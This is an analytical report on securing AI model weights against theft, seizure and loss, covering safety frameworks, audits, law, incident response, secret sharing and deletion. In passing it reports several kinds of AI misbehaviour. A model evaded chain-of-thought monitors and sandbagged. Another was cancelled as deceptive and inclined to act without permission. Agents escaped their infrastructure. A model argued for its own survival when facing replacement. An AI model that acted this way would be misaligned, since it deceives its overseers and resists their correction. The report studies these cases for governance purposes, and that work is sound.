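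The group accepts that about two-thirds of new research methods would leak to secret projects under this arrangement, compared with about 14% if researchers and auditors lived on site and could send nothing out. It calls both figures very rough. It prefers openness because it fears bad decisions by governments and companies more than it fears secret projects. Yudkowsky's idea of closure rests on the opposite judgement.

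The weights would stay secret, protected partly by a limit of about one megabyte a second on everything leaving the research site. Alexander says that stealing them over the network would take decades. But at that speed, a copy of Mistral Large 4 would take only 12 days to send, and 20 years would be enough for more than 600 terabytes, or about 600 copies. The plan depends on future models being far larger, on a tighter limit, or on somebody noticing the theft. It is plausible that somebody would notice, since the site would auction its outgoing capacity and publish a copy of everything it sent.

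*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* identifies a more serious gap in Plan A, which explains in detail how America and China could see and, if necessary, destroy each other's computing power, but has almost nothing on how they would agree what to allow. If America thinks a new model is safe and China doesn't, they need a way to settle the disagreement without destroying each other's data centres.

It is also unclear why a government with this much power over AI companies would leave them in private hands. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised this question, arguing that a takeover would be popular and that the Defense Production Act might allow it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that a president could impose Plan A quickly, because the laboratories are private property and Congress and the courts have their own powers.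 These objections partly offset each other, because the obstacles that would slow Plan A would also slow a takeover, though a president who ignored the law could get past them in either case.

Plan A needs Chinese cooperation as well. According to Cybernews, Trump said on 29 September 2026 that he did not want to work with China's president, Xi Jinping, on governing AI.

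## Safety frameworks, outside audit and law

A developer can accept limits on how it uses its system without giving up control of it. It can publish rules in advance about the safeguards a dangerous model needs, let outsiders check whether it follows them, and comply with laws that make some of this compulsory. This is how the leading AI companies officially manage the danger, rather than by sending drives abroad or building bunkers. Their rules cover misbehaving models and misuse by customers in much more detail than attempts by governments to take a model from its developer.

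### From a test to a safeguard

A safety framework consists mainly of if-then rules. The company picks a type of harm, such as cyberattacks, describes an ability that would make a model dangerous in that area, and tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, the company must put certain safeguards in place before going further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' frameworks by a group that measures AI abilities, found that all three also set conditions for halting development if the safeguards were inadequate. The companies planned to design their tests to bring out everything a model can do. Otherwise, a model could fail a test for lack of good tools, then succeed when a criminal supplies them.

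OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a model that reaches Critical, the safeguards must also work during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The Critical rule matters more for theft and escape, because a spy can steal an unreleased model, and an unreleased model can break out of its test environment.

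A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Everyone involved works for OpenAI or sits on its board. Almost all the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 lost their seats soon afterwards, so their successors have a reason to hesitate before overruling him.

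### GPT-6 Astra crosses the line

OpenAI first applied the Critical rule in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find unknown flaws in many important, well-defended systems and build working attacks on them, without human help
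- it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements, without waiting to be sure that the model was dangerous. The requirements included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights. Pausing early was sensible, because proving that a model is dangerous takes weeks, and in that time somebody could steal it or it could do damage.

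OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the deciding evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. But a model's training data may describe known flaws, so OpenAI made a second test from 20 serious, more recently revealed flaws in V8, part of Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser, and it built an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a single file.

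OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later. The framework allows this because reaching a threshold requires safeguards but doesn't prohibit release. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them later to people who defend computer systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that its safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

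In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that used tricks to get around its training, compared with 59% for Sol. About one in twelve still got through, and a determined attacker can keep trying, so OpenAI added software that looks for abuse across whole conversations and set stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a more worrying result about the company's monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. When OpenAI told Astra to evade these monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. If a model can hide an ability, its developer may never learn that it has crossed a threshold, and so may never apply the safeguards that threshold requires.

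OpenAI found this mostly in tests where it had asked for such behaviour. Otherwise, Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security restrictions. In one test with decoy targets, Sol tried to break into them 56% of the time and Astra never did. But a model that recognises a decoy may behave well only because it has detected the test. The results are reassuring about Astra in ordinary use, but they make the same tests harder to trust for a more capable model.

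### Promises a company can take back

A company can change a safety framework that it wrote itself. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published plans for safety work and reports on risk.

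A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will build the dangerous system anyway, and the careful company will have less influence over how they do it. But the new exception applies in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners. With several companies near the front, few can claim a significant lead for long.

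OpenAI adopted a similar exception in 2025. AiNews quotes a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company has such a clause, one reckless developer can give all the others grounds to loosen their rules.

Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision had nothing to do with any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Altman treated this as a normal product decision. Companies can evidently delay or cancel a model without a binding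 commitment to do so, but outsiders can't rely on them to do it.

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before their models could exceed human abilities by more than an agreed amount. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI argued that common standards would let a company be cautious without falling behind. Anthropic's exception also tries to keep cautious companies from falling behind, but does so by lowering the standard.

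OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one half in one place and one eighth in another, the geometric mean is one quarter, and the perplexity is the inverse, four. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

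OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that these figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Two companies that divide text into different tokens can get different figures for equally good predictions. A developer could stay within the limit while training its model to reason much better. InfoCom adds that OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

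### Arguing that a training run is safe

A safety case is a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas a capability threshold lets the developer continue until a test finds something dangerous. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use it to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release.

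A safety case for a training run might claim that the model cannot harm anyone outside the company. The developer could support this with three narrower claims: the model has no route to the internet, monitors would notice if it found one, and staff would stop it in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, so a critic can see where the argument is weak.

The critic should also ask whether the safeguards might fail together. If two monitors each miss one escape attempt in 100 and their failures are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. If the same trick fools both, as many as one in 100 could get past them.

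On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

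The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the guidelines. Developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, use their newest models to attack their own test environments, and store records where the models can't change them. They should also keep automated graders from seeing a model's chain of thought. A grader that marks down suspicious reasoning could teach the model to hide its intentions, which would make the monitors useless. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not how a company uses or sells the finished model.

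OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, and it described a wider process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now has to pass one safety review before employees can use it for practical work and another before customers can use it. OpenAI also considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access.

However, OpenAI judges its own arguments. A nuclear regulator can read an operator's safety case and refuse permission to start the reactor, whereas OpenAI's decisions go at most to its own advisory group and board committee. In its 2024 sketches of such arguments, Anthropic expected a full safety case to run to hundreds of pages. Few people outside the companies have the time and technical skill to assess one and the authority to reject it.

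David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including Astra's, has since resigned. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that the industry needs to look beyond specific rules and laws to its culture. His experience writing those reports gives the criticism weight. A company can complete every document and still treat a warning as an obstacle to the next release.

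### Letting outsiders in

Anthropic committed in September 2026 to having independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators can see a dangerous result months before release, whereas outsiders with ordinary access can test only the finished product. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a body for common safety standards by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

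The access that makes such audits useful also increases the number of people a spy could bribe. Evaluators could work through the kind of restricted interface that RAND recommends for a company's own researchers, but then they would have to trust the company's equipment to report the results accurately.

AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that the audits and federal rules under discussion in September would not have addressed the cause of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had deliberately turned off some protections for a test, and its agents escaped through a flaw in OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also argues that large companies can afford auditors and compliance departments more easily than the smaller developers who publish their model weights.

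The objection about causes is partly out of date, because the following month the US government published detailed advice on containing AI agents. An auditor could also have asked why the protections were off. The objection about cost is harder to answer, although a rule that applies only to the largest developers would spare most developers that cost.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest requirements. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign it agree to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights or a model copying itself out of the company's systems, within five days and, with some exceptions, to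 use independent evaluators. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights from theft by outsiders or its own staff, and how it would respond to a critical incident. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and fines can reach $1 million per violation. A company may weaken its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

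California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the theft of model weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. So if a foreign agency copied a model and nobody had yet been hurt, SB 53 alone would not require the company to report it. This is a serious gap, because the best time to respond to a theft is before the thief uses the model.

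In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets the European and Californian rules. It applies to models OpenAI has released, and to some internal models only where they might get around human oversight. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework goes further than the law in places, and OpenAI can change those parts more freely. According to TensorFeed, Anthropic similarly separates its voluntary policy from its legal one.

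New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline for reporting safety incidents to 72 hours. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two more bills, which created the first state system for independent AI audits. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has subpoenaed OpenAI over recent incidents and joined more than 20 colleagues from other states in urging Congress to regulate large models.

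Congress could also override the state laws with a federal one. OpenAI has proposed such a law, which Thezvi describes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The proposal resembles Illinois's SB 315 and would make evaluations compulsory without letting the government block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised the blueprint for specifying the override in much more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on. If Congress passed the override first, the states would lose their powers before anything had replaced them.

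For now, the main national arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It commits them to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

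These laws and the accord give governments more information about AI companies, and some also give governments the power to punish those companies. None of them limits a government that wants to take a model. A developer that fears its own state may even see the reporting rules as a threat, because officials can learn from the reports which company has a model worth taking.

### Planning for a loss of control

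OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an unusually specific emergency rule. Monitors alert the safety, security and research teams when a model has probably broken through a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a good rule because they can stop a valuable experiment without first proving that a disaster is happening.

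OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, so an hour might pass before anyone stops the model. In that time, an ordinary one-gigabit connection can carry 450 gigabytes, more than the size of the 2-bit version of Mistral Large 4. Network limits should prevent such a transfer, and OpenAI's September guidelines recommend pausing affected runs automatically. In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, according to its *Safety* news page.

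Google DeepMind's published framework is less specific. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes its provision that company bodies such as the AGI Safety Council will review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. Approving a plan only at that point leaves little time to find out whether it works.

On 16 October 2026, NIST and two American security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published the most complete public guidance. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises their ten voluntary practices for what the agencies call control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. The agencies exclude cases where a criminal uses hidden instructions to trick the agent into the same actions, because somebody did instruct the agent.

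The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will often find weaknesses. When an agent escapes, the developer should shut it down, pause similar agents, cancel any passwords it has obtained and save the evidence. Before restarting, the developer should rebuild the system from versions known to be sound and check that the new controls would have caught the incident. If the escape happened during training, the developer should also avoid fixes that make bad behaviour harder to detect.

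This advice gives a developer two reasons to keep copies of its weights, both unrelated to hostile governments. The developer needs a clean earlier version to rebuild from, and investigators need the weights of the model that misbehaved so they can study them. The developer already knows the second model is dangerous, so that copy needs at least as much protection as the first.

The practices are mainly for companies that train and test AI agents, and TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* criticizes them for neglecting the victims. Its author, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts about 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, and says that about half reached an outside party. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about one breach. Mitiga has an interest in selling protection, but the delay is bad even without exaggeration.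 SB 53's 15-day reporting limit might not have helped, because many such incidents don't meet the law's definition and the reports go to the state, not to the victim.

NIST also plans to revise its general guide to computer incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants at a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures could move faster than human responders. Japan AISI's *AI-IRS*, a framework for responding to AI incidents, warns that a company that can't tell how far a problem has spread may shut down much more than it needs to. Such a shutdown could be worse than the fault itself for a hospital or power company that depends on the model.

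If an AI system had already spread across the internet, its developer's emergency plan would be of little use. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND examined what governments might do. The options included releasing another AI to hunt it, shutting down much of the internet, and exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth to destroy electronics. All of them could do great harm and none is certain to work, which is a strong argument for spending money on measures that take effect before a system spreads.

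Neither OpenAI's half-hour rule nor the agencies' ten practices tells staff what to do if soldiers arrive at the data centre or someone kidnaps a keyholder. The informal plans concentrate on such events because their authors doubted that they could trust the people in authority. The formal rules assume that a lawful company and a lawful government are still in charge, so each informal measure has a counterpart that solves a somewhat different problem:

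| Informal measure | Formal counterpart | What only the informal measure covers | What only the formal counterpart covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore copies | Trusted versions of the weights for recovery, with records of each incident | A home government that confiscates or destroys the system | Checking that a copy is sound and that it is safe to run again |
| Relocation | Agreed conditions for pausing and restarting work | Continuing after a hostile government closes the project | Stopping when the model itself is the danger, wherever the team works |
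| Protected site | Security requirements in frameworks, the EU AI Act and SB 53 | Kidnapping and threats against staff | Escape by the model and misuse by customers |
| Secrecy | Published frameworks, outside audits and incident reports | Ideas that rivals could use to build their own system | Faults that insiders miss or prefer to hide |
| Right to leave with the project | Legal protection for whistleblowers and oversight by a board committee | Carrying on the work under different owners | Raising the alarm without taking a dangerous system elsewhere |

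## Whether extra copies lower the risk

Yudkowsky's offshore copies would make a developer less likely to lose its model, while following RAND's advice to keep few copies would make theft less likely. Whether an extra copy is worth having depends on how much it changes each of these chances, and on whether loss or theft would do more harm.

### What each full copy adds

Suppose a developer keeps complete copies of a model's weights at n sites. In a given year, each site has a probability p of leaking its copy to a thief and a probability q of losing it in a fire, a raid or a technical failure. If what happens at each site is independent of the others, the chance that none of them leaks is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The developer loses the model only if every site loses its copy, which has probability q^n.

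Nobody knows the true values of p and q, so this example uses 2% and 5% as an illustration. Each year, a developer with one copy then has a 2% chance of a leak and a 5% chance of total loss. With five copies, the chance of total loss falls to about one in three million, but the chance of a leak rises to 9.6%.

Most of the benefit comes from the second copy, which cuts the chance of total loss from 5% to 0.25% and raises the chance of a leak from 2% to about 4%. On these figures, the second copy is worth having unless a leak would be more than about 2.4 times as bad as losing the model. A third copy adds nearly two more percentage points to the chance of a leak but cuts the chance of loss by less than a quarter of a point, so it is worth having only if losing the model would be at least eight times as bad as a leak.

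Someone who fears delay above all, as Yudkowsky did in 2000, has good reason to keep many copies. But if he was right in 2017 about what a thief could do, even a second copy is a mistake.

### Splitting a key among several people

A developer can avoid much of this conflict by encrypting the weights. An encrypted file is useless without its key, so the developer can store copies in many places at little risk as long as it protects the key. Encrypting the key would create another key to protect. A single well-guarded key is hard to steal but easy to lose, and extra copies would make it easier to steal.

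Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) shows how to divide a secret into n shares so that any k of them restore it and fewer than k reveal nothing. The paper begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

Shamir used a polynomial instead, because two points determine a straight line, three determine a quadratic curve, and so on. For example, the secret 9 can be split into five shares, any three of which restore it.

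1. The developer picks a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of shares, here 17, and replaces every result with its remainder after division by 17.
2. It picks two random numbers, here 4 and 2, and writes the quadratic q(x) = 9 + 4x + 2x². The secret is the constant term, which is the value of the quadratic at x = 0.
3. It calculates q(1) to q(5), which come to 15, 8, 5, 6 and 11, and gives one numbered result to each keyholder.
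4. It destroys the quadratic and its own copy of the secret.

Any three keyholders can now work out the quadratic and read off its constant term. The first three can use a shortcut, because q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3) for every quadratic. Their shares give 45 − 24 + 5 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 17.

Two keyholders together learn nothing about the secret. The first two can calculate 45 − 24 = 21, but they still need to add the third share, which could be any number from 0 to 16. Each possible share gives a different secret, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely. A real key is a far larger number, but the same reasoning applies.

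Each share is about as long as the secret. Splitting the weights of Mistral Large 4 directly would produce five shares of about 1.05 terabytes each. A typical encryption key is only 32 bytes, so a share of it fits on a slip of paper. It is therefore more practical to store copies of the encrypted weights in many places and split only the key.

A thief must obtain at least three of the five shares. There are ten possible sets of three, and with the same illustrative figures, each has a 0.02³ × 0.98² chance of leaking while the other two shares stay safe. Adding the small chances that four or five leak gives a total of about 0.008% a year. The developer loses the key if at least three shares disappear, which has about a 0.12% chance of happening. Both risks are far lower than those for a single full copy.

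Shamir also described how to replace the shares without changing the key, by choosing a new quadratic with the same constant term. A spy who steals one share this year and two more after the replacement can't recover the key, because the old share can't be combined with the new ones. But the key stays the same, so someone who copied the encrypted file years ago can still open it if three current shares leak.

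The scheme also lets a company give important people more shares. In Shamir's example of a company that signs cheques, the president holds three shares, which is enough to sign alone. An AI developer that copied this would lose its protection against a chief executive who wants to take the model.

### When the model has to run

These figures apply to a stored model. A computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and while they are decrypted, a thief can steal them without any of the shares. A company that runs the model for customers needs at least one site where the weights are decrypted all day.

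If that site has the same 2% chance of a leak and 5% chance of loss, the choices look like this:

| Running site with | Chance of a leak in a year | Chance of total loss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| no backup | 2% | 5% |
| one more full copy | 4.0% | 0.25% |
| four more full copies | 9.6% | 0.00003% |
| encrypted backup, with the key split 3-of-5 | 2.01% | 0.006% |

The encrypted backup makes total loss very unlikely and barely changes the chance of a leak, because nearly all of that chance comes from the running site. Someone who fears theft above all has little reason to object to such a backup, but still has to defend the running site in the ways RAND recommends.

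Researchers have also suggested ways to make running the model safer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes secure multi-party computation, in which the developer splits every parameter into shares and several parties calculate the model's answers together without anyone seeing the whole model. This would probably be much too slow for a large commercial model. A simpler idea is to give each party some of the model's parameters, but researchers have done little work on it. Each party would also know its own part of the model, and without spare copies, the model would stop working if one part were lost.

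*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a purpose-built device to hold the weights, with only a minimal connection to the outside. Engineers might be able to prove more about its security because it would be simpler than an ordinary graphics processor.

Another proposal, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), is for chips to encrypt the weights during training so that only authorised chips could decrypt them. An oversight body would issue the keys, perhaps only if several parties agreed. This would make stolen weights much harder to use. But the developer would need the body's permission to run its own model, so a team that fears a state would want to know who sits on that body before agreeing.

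### What the sites have in common

The weakest assumption in the arithmetic is that breaches of the sites are independent. If one administrator can log in to all five sites, a thief can get into all of them by bribing that person. A flaw in shared software has the same effect, and so does a court order against the company that employs all the keyholders.

Even a small chance of such an event can account for most of the risk. Suppose a single cause has a 0.5% chance each year of exposing every share. The chance of a leak from the split key then rises from 0.008% to about 0.51%, roughly 65 times as high. If a single cause also has a 0.5% chance of destroying all five full copies, the chance of total loss is about 16,000 times the original figure. A sixth copy would barely reduce that chance, but a separate administrator or different software at some sites could reduce it a lot.

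A fault in the backup software can ruin every copy, and developers can easily overlook this risk. If the software encrypted the file incorrectly, every copy is unreadable, and nobody will know until they try to restore one. The developer can check by restoring the model from time to time, but each test brings the whole key together in one place, where a thief could steal it.

People who hold shares are also open to pressure. If any three of five shares can open the store, a kidnapper needs only three keyholders, and a court may be able to jail keyholders until they comply. A developer can reduce this danger by having no more than two keyholders in any one country, for example two in America, two in Britain and one in Japan. No single government could then force open the store, or block it by arresting everyone within its reach, but any two of those governments acting together could do either.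 The arrangement can also fail when keyholders travel or meet, because three of them may then be in the same country.

Spreading the keyholders also makes ordinary work harder. If three people on different continents must approve each restoration, a company recovering from a fire may wait a day or more. If the developer shortens the wait by letting one office collect the key shares, it again has a single point of failure.

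### Which loss is worse

A developer that loses its weights can train the model again if its staff, data and code survive and it can get enough chips. The cost of retraining may also fall quickly. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If so, repeating a training run that cost $78 million, the figure RAND cited for GPT-4, would cost between $1.3 million and $26 million a year later. The developer would also have to pay salaries and would lose months to the delay.

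A retrained model would not be identical to the old one, and the developer would have to test it from the beginning. Retraining also would not help a team whose data centre a government has just confiscated, so losing the last copy could be permanent for that team.

A developer can't take back stolen weights. Barnett thinks that if the thieves shared them with only a small group, the authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but would struggle to confirm that nobody had made another copy.

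Anthropic tries to limit what a thief could do with stolen weights. Its constitution for Claude, which describes how its models should behave, says that Claude should stop treating the people instructing it as legitimate if someone steals its weights. This might frustrate a careless thief, but a capable one could retrain the model to obey.

If a model could help someone kill large numbers of people, having it stolen is usually worse than losing it, at least while the developer can train a replacement. This favours keeping few decrypted copies and an encrypted backup. For an ordinary commercial model, whose theft would mostly cost its owner money, a second full copy may be sensible.

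### Deleting the weights instead of giving them up

A developer that considers theft or seizure much worse than loss might prefer to destroy its model. Yudkowsky allowed for this in his 2017 list when he asked for directors who would accept preparations to erase the disks. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025 until the company rewrote the policy in February 2026, also contained a deletion rule. If a model needed stronger security than the company could provide, the company would first look for an interim measure, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If no such measure was good enough, it would delete the weights. Anthropic expected this to be rare.

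That rule dealt with inadequate security. Deleting a model to keep a state from seizing it makes sense only under narrower conditions. The developer has to believe that the state's use of the model would do more harm than losing it would. The state must also be unable to get another copy or make the same staff train a replacement on the same chips. If it can make them train a replacement, deletion gains only a few months. Destroying the weights after a court has ordered the developer to hand them over would probably be a crime.

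Splitting the key makes deletion much faster. If three of the five keyholders burn their slips of paper, every encrypted copy becomes unreadable, wherever it is, and staff only have to erase the decrypted weights on the running machines. The developer can also choose how many keyholders it takes to destroy the copies by changing the threshold for opening the store. If opening it requires four of the five, any two can make it permanently unreadable.

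The same speed makes deletion dangerous in the wrong hands. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, describes a 2017 attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant. The attackers' software was built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, and investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. A saboteur who gained control of a developer's deletion system could use it to destroy the developer's AI systems without attacking anything else.

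An AI developer could let anyone recommend deletion but leave the decision to the keyholders. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California similarly required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. The keyholders should be slower to act than a refinery operator, because a refinery can restart, whereas a developer that deletes its last copy by mistake cannot restore it. Grounding an aircraft is also reversible, as when American regulators barred the Boeing 737 MAX from flying in March 2019 and later let it return after repairs.

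Even a developer that deletes every copy of a model's weights will have trouble convincing anyone that it has. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Ordinary training leaves copies on many chips, and engineers also save versions of the model during training, called checkpoints. Tamper-proof logs don't rule out remaining copies, because someone might extract the weights by measuring the hardware while it runs, and the developer could do this more easily than any outsider.

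Computer scientists have methods for proving that a device has wiped its memory. In a simple version, the verifier fills the memory with random data and then asks for it back, which leaves the device no room for anything else. The device can cheat if another machine helps it to answer. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three protocols that remain secure against such help as long as communication with the other machine is fairly slow. But checking every computer in a data centre would not reveal whether copies are kept elsewhere.

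Regulators have had to rely mostly on the owner's word that a model has been deleted. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures and to confirm this in a sworn statement. The threat of prosecution may make such a statement sufficient for a photo app, but a government that has just failed to seize the most powerful AI system in the world is unlikely to accept one, and may go on searching for copies and questioning the keyholders. Deletion could therefore leave the staff in as much danger as before.

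### A promise to keep the weights

By contrast, Anthropic committed in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists (*Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, 2025). thezvi's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* praised this as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories.

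Anthropic gives four reasons for preserving the weights of retired models, none of which concerns theft or seizure. Some users value a particular model even after a better one appears, and researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones. More speculatively, the company thinks models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. The fourth reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its survival when it faced replacement, and it sometimes misbehaved when it had no acceptable way to prevent being replaced. An assurance that its weights will be kept may make a model less likely to resist retirement. A developer that prepares to delete its model on short notice gives up some of this benefit.

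Storing a model is cheap compared with keeping it available, since the cost of serving old models rises roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). The company did not promise to do the same for other models.

Anthropic's commitment in Claude's constitution to preserve model weights also allows deletion in extreme cases, such as when the law requires it. The commitment doesn't cover a model still in training that the company has neither released nor used significantly, and this could include the most dangerous model it has.

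A retired model's weights can stay encrypted because nobody has to run it every day, so the low figures for a split key apply to it more fully than to a model in use. But those figures cover a single year and assume that all five shares exist at the start. If each share has a 5% chance of disappearing every year and nobody replaces the missing ones, the chance that fewer than three remain after 30 years is about 93%. The keyholders can prevent this by checking the shares regularly and replacing any that are missing, which Shamir's scheme allows without changing the others. Anthropic says it will try to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist, and somebody else would then have to take over the checking.

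## Whether a private developer can hold out against a state

A state can steal a copy of an AI model, use the law to make the developer hand it over, or attack the data centre so that nobody can use it. Private developers have done best against legal pressure. In 2026 Anthropic refused an ultimatum from the US Department of Defense, and it still controls its models. Developers have done much worse against theft, and no company can defend a data centre against missiles.

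### What spies have managed to steal

Even governments have failed to protect their most valuable secrets. At its peak the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The FBI checked people's backgrounds, but the Americans relied on Britain to vet Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy who came to Los Alamos with a British delegation. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949, five months before Fuchs confessed.

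The F-35 fighter is a closer comparison, because private companies designed it under military security rules. Chinese hackers spent years collecting data on American military aircraft, including the F-35. Su Bin, a businessman who advised them on what to steal, pleaded guilty in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison. But a thief can use a stolen model's weights as soon as he has the computers, while building a fighter from stolen drawings requires factories and years of testing.

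The clearest case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had pasted confidential material into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google took more than a year to notice. The material described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its supercomputers, not model weights.

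Harris and Harris (2025) make the far stronger claim, in *America’s Superintelligence Project*, that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. They run Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security, and insiders told them that states were regularly stealing model weights. The public cases they cite are less dramatic: phishing emails to OpenAI's staff, the Google engineer, and a stolen Microsoft key that let Chinese hackers read customers' data in the cloud.

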